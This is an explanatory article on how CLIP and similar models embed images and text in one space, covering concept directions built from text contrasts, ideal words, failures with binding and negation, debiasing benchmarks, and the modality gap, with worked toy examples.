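# Linear concept directions in CLIP and other joint image-text embedding spaces

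## How CLIP puts images and text in one space

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Both lists have the same length, so a computer can compare an image with a text directly. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Many later models, including Google's SigLIP, follow this design, and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to learning transferable visual representations.

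Each network is called an encoder, the vector it outputs is an embedding, and the space that image and text embeddings share is the joint embedding space. Because this space includes text, researchers can make a direction by subtracting the embedding of one phrase from that of another, such as "a photo of a man" minus "a photo of a woman". They use these directions to rank photographs by a property or to describe an image's embedding in words. They also use them to try to remove information about gender or background from classifiers that should ignore it, but it is hard to confirm that the information is gone.

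### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP's image encoder is either a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A final linear layer maps each encoder's output into the joint space, and the model then rescales every vector to length 1. All embeddings therefore lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction.

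The comparison itself is a dot product. For two vectors $x$ and $y$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$x \cdot y = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + \dots + x_dy_d = \|x\|\,\|y\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. When both lengths are 1, the dot product is just the cosine of the angle, the cosine similarity. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

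Training works on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. The model computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, $N^2$ numbers in all, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for that of its caption. The contrastive loss, which training makes as small as it can, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right].$$

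The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among the $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$ among the $N$ images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities. The model learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07. The designers capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. At the cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the other's probability, so small differences in cosine can decide a classification.

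CLIP's designers trained it to pick the right caption for an image because that is much easier than writing one. They had first trained a network to predict the caption word by word, but it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 kinds of object, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Training that baseline to match images with captions instead made it a further four times more efficient.

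Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced SigLIP in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. It replaces the multiple-choice format with a separate yes-or-no decision, for each of the $N^2$ combinations, about whether the caption belongs to the image. The loss adds a learned bias to each scaled cosine and passes the result through a sigmoid, so no pair's term depends on the other pairs in the batch.

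Under either loss, a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can have different embeddings. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that the sigmoid loss can fall to zero if every true pair scores above some common threshold and every false pair scores below it. For the half of the contrastive loss that compares captions for each image, the threshold can differ from image to image. These conditions concern how pairs rank, so they allow the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy.

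### A classifier made of sentences

CLIP can sort images into categories that nobody trained it to recognise. The user writes one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The predicted class is the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. This is called a zero-shot classifier because it needs no labelled images.

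Although two large networks stand behind it, the last step is a linear classifier of the most ordinary kind. If $w_k$ is the text embedding for class $k$ and $x$ is the image embedding, then

$$P(\text{class } k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k\cdot x/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{w_m\cdot x/\tau}}.$$

As Radford and colleagues point out, this is multinomial logistic regression with unit-length inputs, unit-length weights and no bias term. The text encoder produces the weights $w_k$, which an engineer would normally fit to labelled examples. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), SigLIP users typically apply the same formula, even though SigLIP was trained with a different loss. SigLIP's learned bias cancels because it adds the same constant to every class score.

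A case with three coordinates instead of several hundred shows the arithmetic. Suppose the embeddings are

- image: $x = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$
- "a photo of a cat": $w_{\text{cat}} = (0.28,\ 0,\ 0.96)$
- "a photo of a dog": $w_{\text{dog}} = (0,\ 0.28,\ 0.96)$

All three vectors have length 1. The cat score is $0.6 \times 0.28 = 0.168$ and the dog score is $0.8 \times 0.28 = 0.224$, so the classifier picks "dog". With the starting temperature of 0.07, it would give "dog" a probability of 69%. With the multiplier at its cap of 100, the same two scores give 99.6%. The large third coordinate of the two sentences doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on the difference $w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}} = (-0.28,\ 0.28,\ 0)$. The dot product of this difference with the image is $+0.056$, and a negative number would have meant "cat".

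On ImageNet, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. Replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. The average is still a single weight vector per class, so the classifier stays linear.

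Weights that come from text can be compared with those of a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on embeddings to test whether some property can be read from them. A linear probe has exactly the same form as the zero-shot classifier, except that its weights come from labelled images. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did about as well, on average, as a linear probe trained on four labelled examples per class. It scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower on most datasets than probes trained on all the available labels. So the image embeddings contain a good deal of linearly readable information that the text weights miss. A sentence's embedding points roughly towards the concept it names, but there is often a better direction nearby.

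### Concepts as directions

Projection measures how much of a direction a vector contains. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Then $x \cdot v$ is how far $x$ extends along $v$, $(x\cdot v)\,v$ is the component of $x$ along $v$, and $x - (x\cdot v)\,v$ is the remainder, at right angles to $v$. In the example above, the line from the cat weights to the dog weights has the direction $v = (-0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0)$, and the image extends 0.14 along it. Subtracting that component leaves $(0.7,\ 0.7,\ 0)$, which scores 0.196 for both classes, so this particular classifier can no longer distinguish between them.

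Such operations are informative about cats, dogs or gender only if the concept lies along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in a vector space. Its best-known example comes from word embeddings, where a 2013 study by Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This example makes the hypothesis look somewhat stronger than it is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that one popular set of word embeddings scored 75% on analogies of this type but under 30% on a larger and more varied test.

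The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature linearly, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version is that only some features are linear. Lee and colleagues object that hardly any finding could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not among the "some". They propose making the claim about one named feature, in one model, at one location in the network, on one set of data. They also distinguish whether a feature is present from whether the model uses it. A successful linear probe shows only that the feature is present in readable form. Showing that the model uses it to produce its output requires changing the representation and observing the effect.

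There is a decent argument that CLIP in particular should be close to linear. A caption usually mentions only part of a picture, so the same text vector for "a cat" has to score well with pictures of cats on sofas, on people and in snow. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) formalized this argument as a theorem in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They assume that concepts are two-valued, and that linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts work on all the others and give the same answers whichever valid set of combinations they were trained on. Under these assumptions, every embedding is a sum of parts, one per concept, and the directions for different concepts are at right angles to each other.

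Those assumptions are demanding, and real models only partly match the conclusion. Uselis and colleagues used image sets that combine factors such as shape, size and colour. They estimated the part for "red" by averaging the embeddings of all red images, did the same for every other value, and measured how well sums of these parts reconstructed the actual embeddings. Across CLIP, SigLIP and a vision-only family, DINO, the sums accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance, against 12 to 42% for a random baseline. These figures cover only the part of the space that probes for these concepts use, not whatever else an embedding contains. Directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. Models with a better fit also recognised unfamiliar combinations more accurately. *Do vision models know that three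 is three?* (2026) also cites findings that linear readouts can recover many ordered attributes from popular vision encoders. Treating a concept as a direction in CLIP is therefore a useful approximation, but it leaves much of the variance unexplained.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and FairFace

Most experiments on removing a concept from CLIP use the same few datasets. Two of these datasets pair a class with a spurious attribute, a property that is correlated with the class in the data but does not define it.

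Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a classifier that uses only the background does very well on those images. Bird type and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

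*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA. The dataset contains about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 people, and each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, according to *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017). The usual task, following Sagawa and colleagues, is to tell blond hair from dark hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

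Average accuracy is a poor guide on data like these. Someone could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose barely one point, if the average weights each group by its share of the training set. The standard measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of class and attribute the classifier handles worst. Researchers report it next to the average, and the gap between the two indicates how far the classifier leans on the attribute. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, give figures for zero-shot CLIP that can stand beside those of an ordinary network trained on each dataset:

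| Classifier (accuracy in %) | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on the dataset (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ResNet-50 (Chuang and colleagues) | 77.3 | 39.6 | 82.3 | 75.9 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ViT-L/14 (Chuang and colleagues) | 84.4 | 45.3 | 87.6 | 72.8 |

The trained network learned its bias from the imbalanced training set. Zero-shot CLIP did not fit its weights to that set, yet its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its bias must come from the image embeddings or the text weights. The larger CLIP model is better on average on both datasets but slightly worse on CelebA's worst group, so scale alone doesn't obviously fix the problem. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also depends on how the groups are weighted.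 The test set splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues reweighted their average to match the training proportions. For a classifier that does poorly on the rare groups, a plain average over the same test images is lower.

Experimenters use FairFace to check whether a model treats groups of people differently. It labels faces by race, gender and age, which are protected attributes, meaning that a classifier's output should not depend on them. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, and balanced them across seven race groups because existing face datasets were overwhelmingly white. Three crowd workers labelled each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two agreed. They later rechecked by hand the cases where a trained model disagreed with the label. The labels therefore record how a face looked to strangers,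 which may not match how the person would describe themselves.

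## Concept directions built from text prompts

In the cat-and-dog example, the classifier's decision depended only on the difference between two sentence embeddings. Such a difference is a text contrast if the two prompts differ only in the concept of interest. Researchers also build directions from a single prompt, from the average of many contrasts, or from several contrasts that span a subspace. These behave quite differently when applied to images.

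### From one prompt to a subspace

As an example, suppose a made-up joint space has three coordinates. The first records whether a doctor is present. The second records gender, with positive numbers for male. The third records modality, with −1 for text and 1 for an image. To keep the arithmetic simple, the vectors do not have length 1.

| Input | Doctor | Gender | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: "male doctor" | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
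| Text: "female doctor" | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Text: "a man" | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Text: "doctor" | 1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Image of a woman doctor | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Image of a man doctor | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

The simplest candidate for a gender direction is the embedding of "a man". Its dot product is −1.2 with the image of the woman and −0.8 with the image of the man. The image of the man scores higher, as it should, but both values are negative because the modality coordinate contributes most of each. The embedding combines a gender component with a component shared by every other sentence, and here the shared component is twice as large.

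Subtracting the embedding of "female doctor" from that of "male doctor" gives $(0, 1, 0)$. The doctor and modality coordinates cancel because both prompts mention a doctor and both are text. The two images now score −0.4 and 0.4, so zero is a sensible threshold.

Naming a gender in both prompts matters because the plain prompt "doctor", with a gender coordinate of 0.2, is not midway between them. Treating it as neutral builds a male lean into the result. Directions are harder to build for concepts without an opposite. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tiger, for example, has no opposite. The paper also reports that antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP's space, so flipping the sign of "day" does not give "night". For "tiger", the researcher has to choose what to subtract, and "tiger" minus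 "lion" isolates something different from "tiger" minus "animal".

In a real model, the contrast for doctors differs a little from the contrast for nurses. Averaging over many nouns or sentence templates reduces these quirks. With $t(\cdot)$ for the text embedding and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the nouns, the average contrast is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[t(\text{male } c_i) - t(\text{female } c_i)\big].$$

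Averaging $n$ contrasts keeps the part they share at full length, while the parts specific to each contrast, if they point in unrelated directions, shrink by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$.

Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, the differences among the embeddings of FairFace's seven race labels can span six dimensions. For such concepts, the subspace of all weighted sums of the contrasts can replace their average. Uselis and colleagues found that ordered and continuous properties needed at most four dimensions in image embeddings, and often no more than two, while discrete properties needed more. However, a subspace can easily grow too large. Twenty slightly different gender contrasts span up to twenty dimensions, most of which would describe the nouns in the prompts.

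A researcher with labelled images can find a concept direction without text. One method subtracts the mean embedding of the images labelled female from the mean of those labelled male, and another trains a linear probe and uses its weights. In the toy space, the first method gives $(0, 0.8, 0)$, which is parallel to the text contrast. With real photographs, if the women in the dataset smile more often than the men, the fitted direction also includes smiling. A text contrast avoids that problem and needs no labels, but it includes any other associations the text encoder has with "male" and "female".

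### Sums of ideal words

A gender contrast from doctors is useful for nurses only if both professions give roughly the same vector. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, turned this into a theorem. They call a set of embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum of separate parts, for instance

$$u(\text{gender}, \text{job}) = u_0 + u_{\text{gender}} + u_{\text{job}}.$$

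They proved that embeddings are additive exactly when text contrasts are consistent, meaning that the difference between any two embeddings does not depend on what the two have in common.

No real set of embeddings satisfies it perfectly, but the closest additive approximation is easy to compute. The vector $u_0$ is the mean of all the captions, and $u_{\text{male}}$ is the mean of the "male" captions minus $u_0$. Trager and colleagues call these parts ideal words. For a concept with two values, they are plus and minus half the average contrast. An ideal word generally differs from the embedding of the actual word. In the toy space, averaging over the two genders gives a doctor vector of $(1, 0, -1)$, which lacks the male bias of the prompt "doctor".

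The researchers tested ideal words on two datasets whose labels pair an attribute with an object. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 objects, and UT Zappos combines 16 attributes with 12 types of shoe. They compared three ways of building CLIP's class vectors: from a caption for every pair, from separate captions for the adjective and the object ("real words"), and from ideal words, which are computed by averaging the embeddings of the pair captions.

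| Class vectors (accuracy in %) | MIT-States: pair | MIT-States: adjective | MIT-States: object | UT Zappos: pair | UT Zappos: attribute | UT Zappos: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caption per pair | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| Real words | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| Ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

On MIT-States, 360 ideal words did better than 28,175 separate captions, so the information lost in the additive approximation apparently wasn't helping. On the shoe dataset, ideal words were slightly less accurate than separate captions on pairs, but they still beat real words on every measure and were nearly twice as accurate on attributes.

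Part of this additivity comes from shared wording rather than meaning. Trager and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a text encoder that had random weights. Differences between the embeddings of captions that share words, such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue car", were still roughly parallel. The regular pattern required training only for groups with no repeated words, such as "king, queen, man, woman, boy, girl". Parallel differences between templated prompts are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. Additivity was weaker for sets of phrases that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple".

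Modality can be one more term in the sum, as in the toy space, and Trager and colleagues have some evidence that this term cancels in practice. The task was to find a photo of one particular garment from a sentence and five example photos. To the embedding of a sentence about "a shirt", they added the mean embedding of the five photos and subtracted the mean embedding of shirt photos in general. Both means come from images, so the subtraction removes the offset they share. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right photo), multiplied by 100, was 37.0 with the subtraction and 22.1 without it.

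Bhalla and colleagues ran a more direct check of linearity before introducing SpLiCE, their method for writing an image embedding as a sum of a few words. They shrank two images, placed one in the top left and the other in the bottom right of a blank picture, and embedded the result. They looked for the weighted sum of the two original embeddings that was closest to this new embedding. For text, they combined two captions by appending one to the other.

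On three image datasets, the weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a plain average, and the cosine between the best weighted sum and the actual embedding was about 0.76. For captions, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47, and the cosine was 0.88. The weights fit the linear picture well, but a cosine of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the joint embedding's squared length outside the plane of the two originals. Even unrelated images would not score zero, because any two CLIP image embeddings tend to have a positive cosine. Averaging two embeddings also leaves out how the two inputs relate.

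### Which adjective goes with which noun

Additivity has an unwelcome consequence. If the embedding of "red cube" is a sum of a colour part and an object part, then for every image $x$

$$x\cdot t(\text{red cube}) + x\cdot t(\text{blue sphere}) = x\cdot t(\text{blue cube}) + x\cdot t(\text{red sphere}).$$

If text embeddings are additive, the model cannot score both "red cube" and "blue sphere" above both "red sphere" and "blue cube" for a picture of a red cube next to a blue sphere. In Trager and colleagues' probabilistic version of this, text embeddings are additive exactly when the factors, here color and shape, are independent given any image, according to the model. They are not independent for this picture, because the word "cube" makes "red" more likely.

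*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested real CLIP embeddings on such scenes. A bag of words lists what a sentence contains without recording order or structure. Given a computer-generated image and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped, CLIP chose the correct caption 50 to 56% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

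They then trained linear probes on each modality separately, for example to identify the colour of the cube in scenes with two objects. On combinations absent from the probes' training data, accuracy was 95 to 99% for images and 99 to 100% for text. Chance was 12% or 25%, depending on the dataset, but a stricter baseline comes from encoders that the researchers trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the text results are weaker evidence of binding than 100% accuracy suggests. In a second test, on images only, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification remained at chance.

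So both sets of embeddings contain the information, but in different directions. The cosine similarity between the image and text probe weights was only 0.09 to 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to multiply the text embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers. This raised the cosine similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78, and accuracy at choosing the right caption to between 94 and 97%. The matrix slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary one-object classification.

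Subtracting the embedding of "blue cube and red sphere" from that of "red cube and blue sphere" gives a direction that separates the captions but, without the extra matrix, barely separates images. Directions for simpler concepts such as "red" probably work better on images, since zero-shot classification depends on such concepts.

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue more pessimistically that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent basic image content together with any one of binding, spatial relations or negation. For binding, they derive that swapping the attributes of two objects must leave the image embedding unchanged, and that no re-projection can help. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect probes and the success of a single matrix. The proof's first step seems to be the weak one. Many arrangements satisfy the inequalities they require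 for basic content, but the proof places each two-object image at the one position that maximises a particular score, where its embedding is exactly the normalised sum of its two objects' embeddings. Trained embeddings are only approximately sums, and the remainder could encode binding.

### Relations and negation

Kang and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive than their proof. They tested CLIP, SigLIP and four related models on WhatsUp, a test in which the model chooses among four descriptions of where objects are. Accuracy was between 24 and 33%, against 25% for guessing. On two yes-or-no style tests of location, it was between 46 and 52%, against 50% for guessing. A text contrast such as "left of" minus "right of" is therefore unlikely to separate images well by object position in these models. When the researchers instead compared every word with every image patch and trained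 a small network on the resulting grid, accuracy on WhatsUp reached 64%. The grid keeps the position of each patch, which is largely lost when a single image embedding is compared with a caption.

Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix did raise accuracy on a different test of relations from 63% to 82%, so the final embeddings may contain some information about relations. Some of that gain could come from learning to give shuffled sentences lower scores regardless of the image.

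CLIP handles negation even worse. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that includes multiple-choice questions with four captions per image. On one set of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right caption stated what was present, but only 3% when it stated what was absent. This is far below the 25% expected from guessing, because CLIP gives higher scores to captions that mention objects in the picture, even when the caption says those objects are absent. The embeddings of "a dog" and "no dog" are nearly the same. Larger models did no better, and neither did SigLIP.

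An obvious explanation is that people seldom caption a photograph with what is missing from it, so the training data contain little negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that no more than 0.7% of pretraining captions contain negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) adds that these captions often do not match their images. Newer training methods help only partly. *HANCLIP* (2026) improves results on NegBench, but less for captions that mention only what is absent than for those that also mention what is present.

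It is better to avoid "no" and "without" in a text contrast, because they can leave the two prompts with almost the same embedding. The difference between the embeddings is then short, and rescaling it to length 1 mostly magnifies incidental effects of wording. For CelebA, whose labels are "blond" and "not blond", Chuang and colleagues wrote prompts that contrast blond hair with dark hair.

A separate direction for the word "no" would not solve this either. Adding a fixed vector $n$ to a query changes the score of image $x$ by $x \cdot n$, whatever the query negates. The same vector therefore cannot lower only the scores of kitchens with a fridge for one query and only the scores of shops with a cashier for another.

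Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, addressed the problem inside the text encoder. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions. Its accuracy was at least 99% by the encoder's fourth layer. They then moved each hidden vector $h$ slightly towards the classifier's unit-length direction $v$, replacing it with $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha\|h\|v$ at every layer, with $\alpha = 0.13$. On 900 short queries, the share with a correct top result rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by an image-reading chatbot. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples scored 53.1%. Because the shift happens inside the encoder, later nonlinear layers can presumably combine the signal for "no" with the object it applies to, which they cannot do when a constant is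 added to the final embedding.

### Describing a difference

A text contrast subtracts the embedding of one description from that of another. An alternative is to embed a sentence that describes the difference. Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*. For pairs of classes that CLIP often confused, they asked GPT-4 for a sentence on how the classes differ, then measured the cosine similarity between that sentence's embedding and the difference of the two class embeddings. On five datasets, the average was between −0.19 and 0.08, so the two vectors were roughly at right angles.

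Some mismatch is inevitable because the embedding of a single sentence includes the component that all text embeddings share, while the subtraction removes it. This is why "a man" has a cosine of 0.45 with the gender contrast in the toy space. But the shared component alone does not explain a cosine near zero, and another of their tests avoids it. They subtracted one image embedding from another, which cancels the part the images share, and checked whether the result pointed towards or away from a sentence such as "The first image is larger". CLIP was right only 52 to 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

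Their remedy, PC-CLIP, fine-tunes the text encoder so that the embedding of a sentence about a difference matches the difference between the two image embeddings. It was trained on about 560,000 machine-written comparisons of images from a set of 1,000. Accuracy on the image pairs rose to 59–68%. The cosines between sentences and class differences improved on all five datasets but stayed low, between −0.07 and 0.27. In standard CLIP, subtracting the embeddings of two plain descriptions is safer than embedding a sentence that describes a comparison.

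### Choice of words

Trager and colleagues found that swapping "a photo of a" for "a picture of a" moves CLIP's embeddings much less than changing the subject does. The swap had a larger relative effect when the model had random weights, so CLIP seems to have learned that the two phrases are nearly equivalent.

Richer descriptions have less predictable effects. Sam and colleagues replaced CLIP's short class prompts with longer ones from a language model. Accuracy rose from 55.0 to 59.0% on satellite images but fell from 72.5 to 70.0% on a large set of scenes and slightly on the other three datasets. The experiment used class prompts rather than contrasts, but a contrast is made by subtracting the embeddings of such prompts, so any detail that appears on only one side remains in the result.

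The nouns used to compute a concept direction also affect what it represents. Trager and colleagues fed ideal words from a CLIP text encoder to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When they averaged "green" over several objects and added it to "house", the generator produced a house painted green. When they computed "green" from "house" alone and increased its weight, the picture became more like a greenhouse.

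## The modality gap between image and text embeddings

The toy space with the doctors had a coordinate that recorded only whether a vector came from an image or a text. Real joint embedding spaces have something similar. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to embed 5,000 photographs and their captions from COCO, a standard dataset. The image embeddings and text embeddings lay in two completely separate regions. This separation, called the modality gap, also appeared in models that pair text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences. Researchers still disagree about its cause, partly because they use the word "gap" for different things.

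### Distance, separability and shape

The most common measure is the distance between the two means. For $n$ image embeddings $x_i$ and $n$ text embeddings $y_i$, the gap vector is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i.$$

Liang and colleagues measured a length of 0.82 for CLIP on COCO. The largest possible value is 2, since every embedding has length 1.

Another measure is linear separability, the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts from an embedding alone whether the input was an image or a text. An accuracy of 100% means a flat boundary separates all the images from all the texts, and 50% is no better than guessing. Bangachev and colleagues tested eight SigLIP models on ImageNet and found 100% separability for all of them.

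Neither measure shows whether the two sets of embeddings have the same distribution, with the same spread, correlations between coordinates, and neighbours for each item. Suppose the only image embeddings are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the only text embeddings are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Both means are at the origin and no straight line separates the two sets, but no text embedding is close to an image embedding.

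Distance and separability are more closely linked. A flat boundary that separates the two sets perfectly also separates their means, so the means cannot coincide. They can be very close, though, if the embeddings have little spread in the direction between them, because separability depends on the distance relative to that spread. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, trained a pair of encoders whose means were only 0.06 apart, yet a linear classifier separated the two sets with 100% accuracy. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, reported a model with almost the same distance, 0.05, but a linear classifier was only 54% accurate.

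Bringing the mean image and text embeddings together can leave most of the mismatch between images and their captions. In *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026), centring (subtracting from each embedding the mean of its own modality) cut the gap between the means by 97%, but the average cosine between a centred image embedding and the centred embedding of its caption was only about 0.32. The paper calls this shortfall the distribution gap. The name is slightly misleading because the measure compares pairs, so the gap could be large even between two identical distributions if every image lay next to the wrong caption.

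Comparing neighbours comes closer to testing shape. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) averaged the image embeddings and, separately, the text embeddings of each class in several image datasets. They ranked each class's neighbours in both modalities and computed the share of neighbour pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. On datasets with 100 classes, the share was about 0.5 for both CLIP and SigLIP, as expected from two unrelated rankings. That probably overstates the mismatch, because the measure gives the order of distant classes as much weight as the order of close ones. On a dataset with ten classes, the share was 0.34 for CLIP and 0.50 for SigLIP.

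### Two off-centre shells

Within each modality, CLIP's embeddings are similar to one another. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between pairs of images and 0.51 between pairs of captions. All the similarities were positive. Random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of the smaller CLIP models' joint space, have cosine similarities that average zero and rarely exceed 0.13. Each modality's embeddings therefore lie in a narrow cone, and the two cones point in different directions.

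*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) examines the embeddings before the model rescales them to length 1. Each modality forms a thin shell around its own mean. The image embeddings lie about 7.6 units from their mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.4, and none lie near it. The shells are ellipsoids because some coordinates vary far more than others, and they are tilted because the coordinates are correlated.

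Neither shell is centred on the origin. The mean's length is 0.94 times the size of the shell for images and 1.03 times for text. This offset explains the cones. If a cloud has a mean of length $m$ and a spread of $s$, the expected cosine between two random members is roughly $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$. For these ratios the formula gives 0.47 and 0.51, the same averages Liang and colleagues measured.

Averages hide how much the offset varies from one pair to the next. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, computed the difference between each COCO image embedding and the embedding of its caption. They also did this for whole classes, after averaging all the images and all the captions that belong to each. They reported the length of these differences and their cosine with the mean difference. Multiplying the two gives the part of a typical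 difference that lies along the gap vector, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the part that does not:

| Differences in CLIP | Length | Cosine with the gap vector | Part along the gap | Part off the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, single pairs | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| COCO, class averages | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, class averages | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The part along the gap is the same in all three rows and agrees with Liang and colleagues' 0.82. The rest shrinks when many pairs are averaged, because the differences specific to single images and captions cancel out. Papers often describe the gap as a constant vector, which is a good approximation for class averages on COCO, a fair one for ImageNet, and a poor one for single pairs. Slightly more than half of the squared distance between an image and its own caption is not along the gap vector, so subtracting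 that vector would still leave the two about 0.84 apart.

These lengths also show how CLIP can match images with captions despite the gap. Two unit vectors 1.18 apart have a cosine of 0.30, so an image is less similar to its own caption than to a random other image. For an image and a random caption, the gap length of 0.82 and the two within-modality averages imply a cosine of about 0.15. The loss compares images only with captions, so the relevant difference is between 0.30 and 0.15. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, that difference makes the matching caption $e^{15}$, or more than three million, times as probable as a random one.

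Zhang and colleagues also reported that the gap is orthogonal to the variation within each modality. They computed the cosine between the gap vector and each embedding's deviation from its modality's mean. The cosines averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The average is uninformative because deviations from a mean cancel by definition. The standard deviation is more informative, because a random direction in 512 dimensions would give about 0.04. The embeddings therefore vary along the gap only a little more than along a typical direction, and nearly all the differences among images, or among captions, are orthogonal to it.

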